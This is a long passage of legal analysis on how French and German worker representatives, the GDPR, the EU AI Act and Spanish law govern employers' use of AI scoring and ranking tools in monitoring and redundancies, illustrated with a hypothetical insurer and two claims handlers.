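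Paquette expected the order to affect Groupe Moniteur, another Infopro subsidiary, whose redundancy plan was still awaiting official approval. In October, Monnier (2026) wrote in *Médias* that the courts had sided with the staff "for now".

### After the CSE gives its opinion

A suspension gives representatives some bargaining power because the employer has to wait. Gisi will find it harder to justify eliminating every post if its tests show that the tool can do only half of a sub-editor's job, but it may be able to resume the plan if the tool can do nearly all of the job. The CSE could still recommend keeping the eight sub-editors, but Gisi would not have to agree.

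A suspension is less useful when the employer has already spent the money. France Télévisions had given MedIAGen to 800 people more than a year before the judge intervened, and its managers may have had little interest in reconsidering it. Loiseau argues that judges should suspend a tool only if the employer can still take the CSE's opinion into account and correct how it uses the tool. That condition is fair, but judges should apply it carefully, because an employer that has ignored the duty to consult for long enough could otherwise argue that consultation no longer serves any purpose.

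## What German works councils can block, and what they can only negotiate

A French CSE can only give its opinion on a new tool. If the insurer with 200 claims handlers were German, its works council could keep the scoring tool switched off until the council agreed or the conciliation board ruled, but it could only negotiate over the 60 job cuts.

German works councils' right to block and their weaker right to negotiate both come from the Works Constitution Act (*Betriebsverfassungsgesetz*). Whether the right to block can make up for the weakness of the other depends on how much software counts as monitoring, and on what an employer will concede to get that software running sooner.

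### Software that could monitor staff

Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Act gives the works council codetermination over "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation. Taken literally, this would cover cameras and time clocks but not spreadsheets, which employers rarely buy to monitor staff.

Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, reads it much more broadly. It asks whether a device is objectively capable of collecting or recording information about how employees behave or perform, whatever the employer intends to do with that information. The court explains this test most fully in a decision about headsets, *Beschluss vom 16. Juli 2024* (2024), which cites rulings from 2013 and 2016 that used the same test. It reasoned that employees often cannot tell when a device is collecting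 data about them and usually cannot avoid it, so they may need protection regardless of the employer's motives.

In the 2018 Excel case, an employer that had always entered attendance times by hand began recording them in a spreadsheet. It argued that the program did not change the information, according to the law firm FGvW, but two courts barred it from using the spreadsheet without the works council's consent. The Bundesarbeitsgericht (2018) rejected the employer's attempt to appeal because it considered it obvious that the works council's right covers everyday standard software and has no minimum threshold.

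Even a spreadsheet ranking that falls outside the AI Act would be subject to codetermination, so an employer gains little by arguing that its scoring tool is simple or isn't AI.

In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022), a company wanted to use Microsoft's Office 365 at all its sites. Nobody disputed that the data the package generated could be used to monitor employees. For example, a central administrator could see when any user had been connected to the internet. The court treated the whole package as one device, so the two sides could not exempt its more harmless programs from codetermination.

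The headset case went further, because the headsets could not record anything. Staff at a clothing shop took one from a pool each day to talk to colleagues. Managers could listen in at any time, and the court held that this put staff under constant pressure. Managers could recognise people by their voices or from what they said, and an employee who took off her headset might look as if she had stopped working.

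The retailer's IT department in Dublin could see when each headset connected, but nobody recorded who was wearing it. Under the same decision, that data alone would not have given the works council any rights, because the employer normally has to be able to link the data to individuals. Figures for a group give the council rights only if pressure on the group also affects its members, as the court had once found for six to eight workers who shared a piece rate. If the insurer measured only the average output of all 200 handlers, its works council would probably have no codetermination right over the measurement.

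Freshfields' *Workplace transformation* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, warns that virtually any use of AI falls under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act. The works council has a say because the software can record what employees do, whether or not it replaces them. The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, likewise noted (2021) that the Act expressly makes monitoring technology subject to codetermination but has no such express rule for other uses of digital technology.

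### When the right belongs to another works council

Codetermination applied in both the Office 365 and headset cases, but the local works councils that brought them lost because the right belonged to the central works council. The central council deals with matters that individual sites cannot settle themselves.

An employer cannot bring this about just because it prefers a single rule for the whole company or would find one cheaper. There has to be a compelling need. In the Office 365 case, the need arose because the central administrator could access data from every site. In the headset case, it arose because the Dublin department maintained the system for every shop, since the shop itself had no IT staff.

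The central works council must then settle the whole matter, including any local details. In the Office 365 case, the central council had agreed to the package in April 2019, so the works council at a distribution centre with about 2,000 employees could not reopen the question.

The same result seems likely for many AI tools, because they are cloud services with one central administrator. If the insurer has several offices and runs its scoring tool from headquarters, a council made up mostly of people from other offices may accept the tool on the handlers' behalf.

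### A scoring tool from plan to agreement

Suppose the insurer has only one site and wants to give each handler a weekly quality score.

The employer's first duty arises during planning. Section 90 requires the employer to inform the works council in due time about planned working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", and to supply the necessary documents. The employer must also discuss the effects on employees early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plan. Freshfields warns that some information duties can arise before a company has acquired the licence for a system. Companies with more than 100 permanent employees must also have a finance committee, which the works council appoints. Management must tell the committee about rationalisation plans and new work methods, though it can withhold documents that would put business secrets at risk.

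The council can then bring in an expert. Since a 2021 reform, section 80(3) has deemed an expert necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. This avoids the argument French CSEs have had over whether a project is important enough to justify one. The council and employer still have to agree on the details. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a checklist for employers, says the employer must pay for the expert.

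The reform presumes that a council needs an expert only when the tool is AI, while codetermination applies to any technology that can monitor staff. If the insurer says that its score is an ordinary weighted average, the council keeps its say over the score but may have to prove that it needs help understanding it. The council might also need an expert to find out whether the tool counts as AI.

Negotiations come next, and according to Freshfields the whole codetermination procedure takes anything from a few weeks to several months. The insurer may not introduce the tool until it is complete. If the talks fail, either side can go to the conciliation board, where the procedure under section 76 runs as follows:

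1. The insurer and the council appoint their members and choose a chair. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one.
2. After a hearing, the members vote without the chair.
3. If the vote is tied, they discuss the matter again and the chair takes part in a second vote.
4. Either side has two weeks to challenge the ruling in the labour court on the ground that the board exceeded its powers.

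The insurer pays for all of this. Each side's members tend to support their own side, so the chair often has the deciding vote. If the council stays away, the chair and the members who attend can still rule without it.

A works council that opposes any scoring can therefore veto the tool until the board rules, but it cannot be sure of stopping it after that. The board must consider the interests of both the business and the employees. Covington points out that it can decide whether the insurer may use the tool at all. However, a chair who has to weigh both sides seems more likely to allow the tool with conditions than to ban it.

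### What works agreements contain

The result is a works agreement (*Betriebsvereinbarung*), which binds the employer directly. Employees cannot waive their rights under it without the works council's consent, so the insurer could not avoid the agreement by asking each handler to accept different terms.

According to GÖRG, agreements on IT systems typically describe the system and its purposes, who has access or administrator rights, how the system connects to others and what monitoring is possible. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, the research foundation of the union confederation DGB, publishes an example agreement for Office 365 that covers all company sites, company mobile devices, and full-time and part-time employees.

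For the insurer, the most important clause would be the one limiting what the score can be used for. It might allow team leaders to use the score to decide who needs training but not to issue warnings. The list of connected systems also matters, because if the scoring tool feeds into the personnel system, a score collected for training could be used in a redundancy ranking a year later. A clause requiring new talks before the supplier adds another measure would also help, since an update could extend the tool from counting errors to analysing the tone of emails.

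Either side can normally end a works agreement with three months' notice, but rules on subjects that the conciliation board can decide stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. If the insurer gave notice, it would therefore still have to follow the limits on its use of the score.

### Private accounts

In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled in a case involving a medical technology company that let staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through private accounts. The company had issued AI guidelines without involving the works council, which asked the court for an urgent order banning ChatGPT and similar systems.

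The court refused. As Rödl & Partner's *AI systems in the employment relationship* (2024) explains, it accepted that the browser was a technical device that recorded which sites employees visited. But an existing agreement already dealt with browsers, and the company could not see what anyone typed into a private account. ChatGPT's own provider might store that information, but this put no pressure on staff from their employer. The court also treated the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which lie outside the council's separate right over conduct at work, and it saw no concrete danger to health. (Covington nevertheless tells employers to expect codetermination over clear rules on how staff use AI.)

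The ruling is of little use to an employer that wants to score its staff, because it can't score them without seeing the data. Keßenich, in *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils when Employees use AI Systems*, advises employers to provide accounts anyway, since employees might put confidential information into private ones. An employer that does so probably needs the works council's agreement again.

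The gap may matter more for job cuts. If handlers use private ChatGPT accounts to process files faster, the insurer could conclude from its ordinary output figures that it needs fewer handlers. The works council would have had no say in the tool that sped up the work.

### Personal data and evidence

The Hesse ruling of December 2024, which held that data protection is not subject to mandatory codetermination, concerned a personnel management system. A conciliation board had imposed an agreement that covered the software's functions and set conditions for using log data to check on staff. The works council challenged the agreement, arguing that it did not sufficiently regulate data protection, particularly the processing of employee data in the United States.

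The court upheld the agreement. According to Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025), the court reasoned that a conciliation board can rule only on subjects over which the council has enforceable codetermination, and that section 87 does not apply where legislation already governs the matter, as the GDPR does for data protection. The council can still ask for information and check that the employer obeys the law, and the two sides can agree on data protection rules voluntarily. Simmons & Simmons adds that other regional courts may not follow the ruling.

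The handlers' council could insist on who may use the scores to judge handlers, but not on where the supplier stores them. The line is less clear for a rule that managers may not look at scores more than a year old, which would both protect personal data and limit monitoring. The council would do better to present such a rule as a limit on monitoring.

GÖRG also says that a works council cannot insist on a ban on using evidence, for instance in court. So even if the insurer has agreed to use scores only for training, and the council can enforce that agreement, a judge may still consider the scores when a handler challenges her dismissal.

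The Bundesarbeitsgericht held in its *Beschluss vom 23. März 2021* (2021) that when an employer violates a works council's codetermination right, the council can demand an end to the unlawful situation but not the reversal of its consequences. If the insurer had already issued warnings based on an unauthorised score, the handlers would probably have to challenge them individually.

### A works council's own access to the data

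A works council that has agreed limits on a system also needs to check that the employer respects them, and the simplest way would be to look at the data directly. Heuking's *Permanent Data Access for Local Works Councils* (2026) describes a case in which the Cologne Regional Labour Court rejected permanent direct access to the data.

In 2018, two employers with 20 locations agreed that each local works council could read the time-recording system at any time. The system also recorded why people were absent, including illness and maternity leave. One council used it to make a spreadsheet of every employee's sick days and saved the file without encryption. The data protection officer objected, and the employers then cut off the local councils' access.

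The central works council sued to restore the access and lost. The court held that local councils decide how to carry out their monitoring duties, so the central council could not enforce the access on their behalf without their authorisation. It also held that permanent access went beyond what councils need and conflicted with data protection, especially for health information.

The employers could cite a real breach, because the council had listed colleagues' illnesses in an unprotected file, and this weakens the case for wider access. But the ruling makes it harder for works councils to supervise software that runs continuously. The insurer's works council can request the documents it needs for a particular task, such as a monthly report on how many warnings followed a low score, but it would have to know what to ask for, and the insurer could first review the material and remove anything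 irrelevant.

### When AI counts as an operational change

Different rules apply once the insurer moves from scoring people to cutting posts. Under Section 111, companies with more than 20 employees entitled to vote in works council elections must inform and consult the council about operational changes that may substantially disadvantage the staff or a large part of it. These include reducing or closing an important department, making major changes to the organisation, and introducing entirely new work methods.

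Closing 60 of 200 posts would almost certainly qualify as an operational change. Introducing AI can also qualify without any job losses. Freshfields gives the example of a company that transfers decisions to AI systems, which generate instructions for the staff. If the insurer's software settled most claims and told the handlers which of the remaining files to work on and in what order, the council could argue that the insurer had changed its operations even before anyone left.

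Work methods count as new only if they are a leap in quality that makes previous tasks entirely obsolete, so ongoing improvement does not count. An employer whose AI agent takes over one more type of call with each update might therefore argue that it is only improving an existing process. The staff would see the combined effect by the end of the year, but perhaps no single update would be big enough to start negotiations.

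German law also gives the works council useful rights to discuss the forecast behind a job cut, but the employer still decides. Under section 92, the employer must inform the council about present and future staffing needs, provide supporting documents, and discuss how to avoid hardship. The insurer's forecast that it needs 60 fewer handlers counts as staffing planning whether a manager or a program produced it. Under section 92a, the council can propose alternatives such as shorter hours, retraining or a different investment plan. If the insurer rejects them, it must explain why in writing, because it has more than 100 employees at the site.

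### Whether to cut, and what the cuts cost

If the plan is an operational change, the two sides must negotiate a reconciliation of interests, which covers whether, when and how the change happens. The council could ask the insurer to close 30 posts instead of 60, spread the cuts over two years, or wait for the results of a trial. If the talks fail, either side can ask the Federal Employment Agency to mediate and can then go to the conciliation board. On this subject the board can only try to bring the two sides to an agreement, and if it fails, the insurer may carry out its own plan.

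The insurer must attempt a reconciliation of interests. If it goes ahead without doing so, employees who lose their jobs as a result can claim compensation. It may also owe compensation if it signs an agreement and then departs from it without a compelling reason.

The conciliation board can, however, impose a social plan. It has to consider what the dismissed employees lose and how easily they can find other work, without putting an unreasonable burden on the company or endangering the remaining jobs. It must exclude from the plan people who refuse a reasonable job elsewhere in the company. A claims handler whose skills have lost value because every insurer is buying the same software would have a good argument for more money.

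| Decision at the insurer | What the works council has | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly quality score | Codetermination | Conciliation board decides |
| Forecast of 60 surplus posts | Consultation | Insurer decides |
| Closing the 60 posts | Negotiation over a reconciliation of interests | Insurer decides |
| Compensation for those who leave | An enforceable social plan | Conciliation board decides |
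| Training for handlers whose work changes | Codetermination | Conciliation board decides |
| Guidelines for choosing who leaves | Codetermination | Conciliation board decides |

Where a change consists only of job cuts, the council can force a social plan only if the number of dismissals reaches a threshold. At a site with 200 employees, 37 dismissals are enough, so the insurer's 60 qualify. People who sign termination agreements because of the cuts also count toward the threshold.

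The 45 dismissals planned at the customer service site of 400 fall below the threshold for a social plan, but that threshold applies only if the change consists solely of cutting staff. The company is also introducing an AI agent that may alter the work of the 355 people who stay. If the council can show that the agent brings entirely new work methods or a major reorganisation, it can argue that the 45 should get a social plan after all. This gives the company a reason to describe its AI project as modest.

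The conciliation board cannot impose a social plan on a company in its first four years, unless the company was formed by restructuring an older company. An AI start-up that hired 200 support staff and replaced them with its own product two years later could therefore offer them much less than an older company could.

The right to training in the table comes from section 97(2) and applies when the employer's plans change people's work so much that their skills are no longer sufficient. The council can force the insurer to train handlers for the more difficult claims that the software leaves to people, but not to create enough of those jobs for all 200. The insurer must later consult the council on each dismissal, and the council can then at least object that retraining would have saved the job. Freshfields recommends social plans built around retraining, partly because they can cost less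 than severance payments and new recruitment.

### What the veto is worth in talks about jobs

A works council that cannot directly stop job cuts might still use its power over the software. The claims system that replaces 60 handlers will probably also record how the remaining handlers process their files. If it does, the insurer needs the council's agreement before switching it on, and loses money for every month of delay.

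If each handler costs the insurer €60,000 a year, the 60 posts cost €3.6 million a year, or €300,000 a month. If the talks over the software delay the savings by four months, the insurer loses €1.2 million, or €20,000 for each person due to leave. The insurer would be rational to offer close to that amount to avoid the delay, for example through higher severance pay or a long training programme.

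Keeping 30 of the 60 posts would cost the insurer €1.8 million a year, so after eight months it would have cost more than the whole delay. A veto that lasts a few months can therefore make redundancies considerably more expensive without making them a bad investment. The added cost might, however, outweigh the benefit of a system that was only just worth buying.

Delay also reduces the number of dismissals, because some staff leave through ordinary turnover in the meantime. If 15% of the handlers leave in a year, a four-month delay means about ten fewer dismissals.

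Even this probably overstates the council's bargaining power. The insurer also has to negotiate over the redundancies, and both sets of talks can run at the same time, so the software talks cost it money only if they last longer than the redundancy talks. The insurer can also take the software dispute to the conciliation board, which can set conditions for monitoring but cannot order the insurer to keep 30 handlers as part of that dispute. A council that wants to trade its consent for jobs has to make the deal before the board rules.

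The insurer could also redesign the software to record no information about identifiable handlers. The council would then lose its right under section 87(1) no. 6, though it could object if an administrator could easily turn the records back on. Such a redesign becomes easier the more completely a system replaces people, because software needs data on a handler's work to help her settle a claim but may record nothing about her if it settles the claim without her. The council's veto is therefore likely to be weakest over the systems that threaten the most jobs.

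Timing is also a problem, because an employer might get the council's consent to introduce the software one year and announce redundancies the next. The council could ask for a promise of no dismissals in the first agreement, but the promise would be voluntary, because the conciliation board cannot impose one. It also would not automatically stay in force after the agreement ended, as the limits on monitoring would. A careful council would ask for a fixed term of several years instead of relying on the usual three months' notice.

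In a company with several sites, the central works council may negotiate over the software while the council of a single affected office handles the job cuts. The office's council then has a stronger reason to bargain, but it has no veto to use as leverage.

Employers describe the councils' position as much stronger. The employers' association BDA complains that councils can delay talks on a reconciliation of interests and a social plan long enough to effectively block urgent restructuring, Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported. The complaint suggests that delay gives councils some bargaining power. The BDA's proposal to let employers decide alone after a deadline would remove much of that power. Its proposal to allow provisional decisions in urgent cases would do the same if a court accepted that a software launch was urgent.

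The veto generally gives a works council real influence over how an employer uses AI on the employees who stay, but it is more likely to bring those who leave extra money, training or a few more months of work than to save their jobs.

### Workplaces without a works council

These rights don't help employees who have no works council. Councils exist in only 7% of German workplaces and represent about a third of private-sector employees, down from half in 1996, according to German Economic Institute figures in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung report.

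The other two-thirds work for employers that can introduce a scoring tool without a works council's agreement. These employees still have individual rights under data protection and dismissal law, and some may have a union that can negotiate for them, but they cannot call on the conciliation board.

Staff can elect a works council after the tool has arrived. Covington advises employers that a new council can claim codetermination over systems that were running before the election, so the insurer would have to negotiate over a score it had used for years. That helps with monitoring, but it doesn't help handlers who have already lost their jobs.

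Some people on the union side doubt that individual works councils can manage the risks of AI, even in companies that have one. Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, writes that councils are doing their best to limit those risks but that standards above company level will be essential in the medium term. Klengel directs the Hugo Sinzheimer Institute, so he might be expected to want more regulation. But the coverage figures support his view, because a law or an industry-wide collective agreement could also protect staff who have never elected a council.

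## Using algorithms to choose who is dismissed, and what must be disclosed

If the insurer's program ranks a claims handler among the bottom 60 of 200, she will want to know why, but her representatives need to know earlier, while the insurer can still change how it selects people for dismissal. EU redundancy law entitles them to part of the explanation before the dismissals. German law also restricts the grounds on which the insurer may prefer one handler to another, which probably protects her better than most disclosure rules do.

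### What the employer must put in writing

Under Article 2(3) of the Collective Redundancies Directive, the employer must give representatives all relevant information "in good time during the course of the consultations". It must in any event tell them in writing:

- why it plans the redundancies, and over what period
- how many workers it plans to dismiss and how many it normally employs, by category
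- the criteria it proposes for selecting people
- how it will calculate any redundancy payments that go beyond national law.

The EU's Collective Redundancies Directive requires employers to disclose selection criteria only where national law or practice lets them set the criteria. A German insurer may therefore have less to disclose than one in a country without statutory criteria. The employer must also send the public authority a copy of the information it has to give workers' representatives, except the method for calculating redundancy payments. The authority must then look for solutions to the problems the redundancies raise, but the directive does not require it to check whether the criteria are fair.

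Representatives can use the word "proposes" to argue that they should receive the criteria before the insurer runs the program for real. Once the list of 60 names exists, every change to the criteria saves one colleague by putting another on the list, which makes changes much harder to negotiate.

### Inputs, weights and the final list

The directive does not define "criteria", and with a ranking program the word could mean several things. The insurer might write that it will select on output, accuracy and attendance. Representatives would then know the program's inputs, but they could not work out who is likely to be dismissed.

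Take two handlers, Petra and Jonas, whom the program rates out of 100 on each input:

| | Output | Accuracy | Attendance | Total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Total with weights of 30%, 60% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 60 | 90 | 70 | 71 | 79 |
| Jonas | 90 | 65 | 95 | 83.5 | 75.5 |

Petra ranks lower under the first set of weights and Jonas ranks lower under the second, although neither person's work has changed. Representatives therefore need to know the weights to make the "constructive proposals" mentioned in Article 2(3). They could argue, for example, that accuracy should count for more because the software will settle the easy claims and leave the difficult ones to people.

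A machine-learning model may use weights that nobody chose. If the supplier trained it on ten years of staff appraisals, it gives high scores to handlers who resemble the ones that managers rated highly in the past. An accurate description of the criterion would include this. Representatives would also need to know whose appraisals the supplier used and how often the model misjudges people.

Managers may then change the list. If they replace ten of the 60 names, the program does not explain those ten choices, so the insurer should also disclose the grounds on which managers may depart from the ranking. If they replace nobody, the ranking is in practice the decision. The duty to supply "all relevant information" supports disclosing all of this, but an employer could try to defend a one-line answer.

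### Social selection in Germany

Section 1(3) of Germany's Dismissal Protection Act (reproduced by the Federal Employment Agency) makes a redundancy unlawful if the employer did not sufficiently consider the employee's length of service, age, dependants and any severe disability. The employment lawyer Weller (2011) wrote that other criteria such as performance "shall not be considered".

If an employee asks for the reasons behind the social selection, the employer must give them. The insurer would have to explain how it weighed the four criteria, and describing its software would not be enough.

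An employer may leave people out of the comparison if keeping them is in the legitimate interest of the business, particularly because of their knowledge, skills or performance, or to preserve a balanced staff structure. A performance model could therefore affect who is dismissed, by identifying people for the employer to exempt.

Before making the comparison, the employer must also check whether a transfer could avoid the dismissal. According to Eurofound's *Selection of employees for (collective) dismissals* (2015), a German employer may make someone redundant only if it cannot transfer her, with her agreement, to another department or site, even after further training. A handler the program ranks last may still keep a job if the insurer has a suitable vacancy in its complaints department.

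### Petra and Jonas in court

Suppose the insurer uses the first set of weights, so the model ranks Petra below Jonas. Petra is 52, has worked there for 20 years and has one dependent child. Jonas is 31, has worked there for four years and has no dependants.

Employers can turn the social criteria into points. In an insolvency case, the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *6 AZR 854/11*, the agreed scheme gave one point for each completed year of age, up to 55. The table uses that rule and two made-up ones: one point for each year of service and five for each dependent child.

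| | Petra | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 52 | 31 |
| Service | 20 | 4 |
| Dependent children | 5 | 0 |
| Severe disability | 0 | 0 |
| **Social points** | **77** | **35** |
| **Performance model** | **71** | **83.5** |
| Leaves first under the points scheme | | Yes |
| Leaves first under the model | Yes | |

If Petra and Jonas could do each other's jobs and no exception applied, a court would uphold the points ranking but not the model's, because Petra needs more protection on three of the four criteria and the same on the fourth. According to the text of the Act in Haufe's *Kündigungsschutzgesetz, § 1 Sozial ungerechtfertigte Kündigungen*, she has to prove the facts that make the selection unlawful. She can do that with both handlers' ages, length of service and family circumstances, without seeing the model.

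The outcome would be less certain if the scores were closer. The Act requires only "sufficient" consideration, so a court might let an employer dismiss someone with 77 points and keep someone with 75. Points for age can also overstate an employee's need for protection. In *2 AZR 67/16*, the Bundesarbeitsgericht overturned a ruling in favour of a dismissed employee and sent the case back. It held that someone who can already draw a standard state pension needs much less protection on account of age.

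The insurer could try to keep Jonas as a key employee. It would have a good argument if he were the only handler who understood marine insurance, but a lead of 12.5 points on a general score seems too small to justify an exception. If the insurer treated its 140 highest scorers as key staff, the exception would replace the rule. The Act puts the burden of proof on the employee only for the social criteria, so the insurer should have to prove that the exception applies.

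The insurer could also argue that Petra and Jonas are no longer comparable if the remaining jobs require long training in complex claims and it has given that training only to people with high scores. The model would then have influenced the redundancies a year earlier, when the insurer used its scores to choose whom to train. A works council may therefore protect Petra better by negotiating over access to training than by waiting for the redundancy list.

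Age bands would have a similar effect. In *2 AZR 42/10*, the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that EU law on age discrimination allows German employers to consider age in choosing whom to dismiss, and to choose within age groups to keep a balanced mix of ages. If the insurer selected separately among handlers under 40 and among those over 50, Petra would compete with colleagues of her own age, and Jonas's 35 points would not help her.

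The employer in that case had also agreed on a list of 31 names with its works council, as part of a reconciliation of interests. German courts review such a selection only for gross errors. Under the Act, as reproduced by Haufe, they review the relative weight of the social criteria just as lightly if a works agreement or collective agreement has fixed it. So if the insurer's works council signs the program's list, Petra will find it much harder to win, though she could still argue that ignoring the social criteria altogether is a gross error.

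### What the works council can do before a dismissal

Section 95 of the Works Constitution Act (Federal Ministry of Justice translation) requires an employer to get the works council's approval for guidelines on selecting people for dismissal. If they cannot agree, the employer can ask the conciliation board to decide. At sites with more than 500 employees, the council can also demand guidelines. The council at the 200-person insurer cannot demand them, but the insurer still needs the council's agreement or a board ruling before it can impose its own.

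Section 95(2a) applies the same rules when an employer uses AI to draft the guidelines, so the insurer cannot argue that it has no guidelines because software produced the ranking. Covington advises employers that a tool that filters staff for social selection may trigger this right, but that a general assistant that only drafts or summarises text usually would not.

Even before redundancies are proposed, section 94(2) also requires the council's approval for general assessment criteria, so it could negotiate over what counts as good work and how much absences matter. But the council and the employer could not lawfully agree to replace social selection with a performance ranking, because the Dismissal Protection Act would still apply.

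Section 102 covers every dismissal, including low-score dismissals that fall outside the Collective Redundancies Directive. The employer must give the council its reasons and hear the council's views before giving notice. Littler's *Mistakes in Works Council Consultation Prior to Termination in Germany* warns that a dismissal without proper consultation is invalid for that reason alone. If the weekly score led to the dismissal, the insurer should therefore tell the council so.

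The council has one week to object in writing. It can object that the employer gave too little weight to social criteria, broke an agreed guideline, or could have kept the employee in another job or after reasonable retraining. The employer can still dismiss the employee, but must attach the council's objection to the notice.

If the council's objection is valid and Petra sues, the insurer must normally keep employing her, if she asks, until the courts reach a final decision. A court can release the insurer from that duty if her claim has little chance of success, the cost of employing her is unreasonable or the objection is plainly unfounded. The council may have only a week to check all 60 cases if the insurer submits them together. Seeing the social points and the model's ranking side by side would help it start with people such as Petra, who rank very differently under the two systems.

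The council and the employer may also agree that every dismissal needs the council's approval, with the conciliation board deciding disputes. An employer has little reason to offer this unless it wants something in return, such as faster approval of its software.

### What a handler can learn through the GDPR

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a handler can also ask her employer for the personal data it holds about her and for meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2025), a German political foundation, notes that many algorithmic management systems rely on individual workers' data, so the GDPR probably applies to these systems. Petra could find out what the insurer recorded about her output, errors and absences, and correct a mistake.

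Whether she can also learn how the program ranked her depends largely on Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. *Die betriebsbedingte Kündigung* (2024), a guide from the Bavarian employers' association vbw, states that someone with authority to dismiss must sign the notice by hand. Every German dismissal therefore involves at least a formal human step, and the insurer could point to the signature as proof that a person decided.

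The Court of Justice made this argument harder to sustain in *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. By the same reasoning, if managers accepted all 60 names from the program, the ranking might count as an automated decision despite their signatures. The insurer would have a better defence if managers had examined each case and replaced a fair number of names.

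In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a woman could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. A useful answer for Petra would be that ten fewer days of absence would have kept her off the list.

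If a company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the company must disclose.

These rulings concerned consumers and are of limited use in redundancies. Petra can ask about her own data, but she has no general right to see Jonas's, which she would need to compare their scores. She also usually asks after the insurer has chosen whom to dismiss. The GDPR gives an employer a month to reply, and sometimes longer, but a German employee normally has three weeks to challenge her dismissal in court, so Petra may have to sue before she gets an answer. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a labour law commentary, questions whether anyone should have expected the GDPR and the AI Act to protect workers strongly, since both grew out of consumer-oriented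 thinking.

The German works council's right to information partly fills this gap. A legal study reported by the science news service idw concludes that employers must explain to staff how the AI systems used by the employer work, in terms staff can follow. It adds that works councils have extensive rights to information because they must check whether the employer is obeying the law. A council could compare Petra with Jonas without either filing a request.

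### The AI Act from December 2027

The AI Act's high-risk category would cover a program that helps decide whom to dismiss. Under Article 26(7), the insurer would have to inform the works council and the affected staff before using it. Covington warns that employers who don't may face fines.

Those duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Employers' organisations have cited the AI Act as a reason not to pass a new law on algorithmic management, but that argument relies on protections that workers facing redundancy over the next year will not have.

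Even in 2028, representatives may learn little more from the notice than that the insurer uses a high-risk system. The notice will help a works council that did not know about the program, but the council will need other rights to obtain the weights.

The Act's right to an explanation goes further. A person can ask the employer to explain the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected her, and the main elements of that decision. She does not have to show that the decision was fully automated, so she could still ask for an explanation if a manager had signed it. But only individuals have this right, it applies only after a decision, and it might not cover a ranking in a spreadsheet.

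It is unclear whether the right to an explanation already applies. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The right is in a different chapter, so a worker could argue that it took effect in August 2026. The employer could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules defining those systems are among the ones postponed. An employer could avoid the dispute by explaining the decision.

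### Spain's right to know the parameters

Spain's Workers' Statute gives works councils a more direct right to information. A company must tell its works council the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms or AI systems that affect decisions on working conditions, hiring or keeping a job, including systems that profile workers.

A Spanish council could use this right for both the redundancy ranking and the weekly quality scores. Because the clause covers algorithms as well as AI, the insurer could not avoid it by using a spreadsheet. The council also would not have to show that the insurer was planning enough dismissals to count as a collective redundancy, or that managers followed the program without thinking.

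"Parameters" should include weights, because a council that knew only the inputs could not tell whether Petra or Jonas would rank lower. The clause does not clearly require the company to release source code, and a list of parameters might explain little about a large machine-learning model. The council also gets information but no right to approve the ranking. A Spanish council may therefore know more about the program than a German one that has not yet asked for the documents, but have less power to stop the insurer from using it.

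### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The data protection part of the EU's Digital Omnibus could make it harder for workers to get explanations. The European Commission's proposal would give employers broader grounds to refuse a request if the worker is using it for a purpose other than data protection. Petra would want her data as evidence for an employment dispute, which Turki (2026) gives as an example of such a purpose in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

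The proposal would also loosen Article 22. At present, an employer's claim that it needed to automate a decision can be weakened if a human could have made the decision just as well. Under the proposal, that alone would no longer show that automation was unnecessary. The insurer could more easily argue that it needed an automated ranking even though its managers could compare 200 people themselves.

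Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined the proposal for the ETUC-linked European Trade Union Institute. They applied its rules to four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or successful claims, including drivers' cases against Uber and Ola. They concluded that workers might have to write more specific requests, contest refusals or seek legal help to get data their employer already held. Turki quotes Ponce Del Castillo as warning that workers whose employer monitors them illegally may lack the evidence to prove it.

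Rerunning old cases shows which new arguments employers would have, but not how often judges would accept them. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the package, so it has no better estimate of the effect on workers. It estimates administrative savings of up to €5 billion by 2029.

An employee negotiating over severance may ask for thousands of emails mainly to put pressure on her employer. But a rule based on the purpose of a request would also apply to Petra, who needs a few facts about her own ranking. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities have suggested a better test, under which refusals would depend on whether the person intends to abuse the right, because the GDPR also protects rights other than privacy. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung likewise warns that the proposed changes weaken provisions crucial for data protection at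 work.

The member states' governments have moved away from parts of the proposal. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data. The definition matters because workers can request only personal data.

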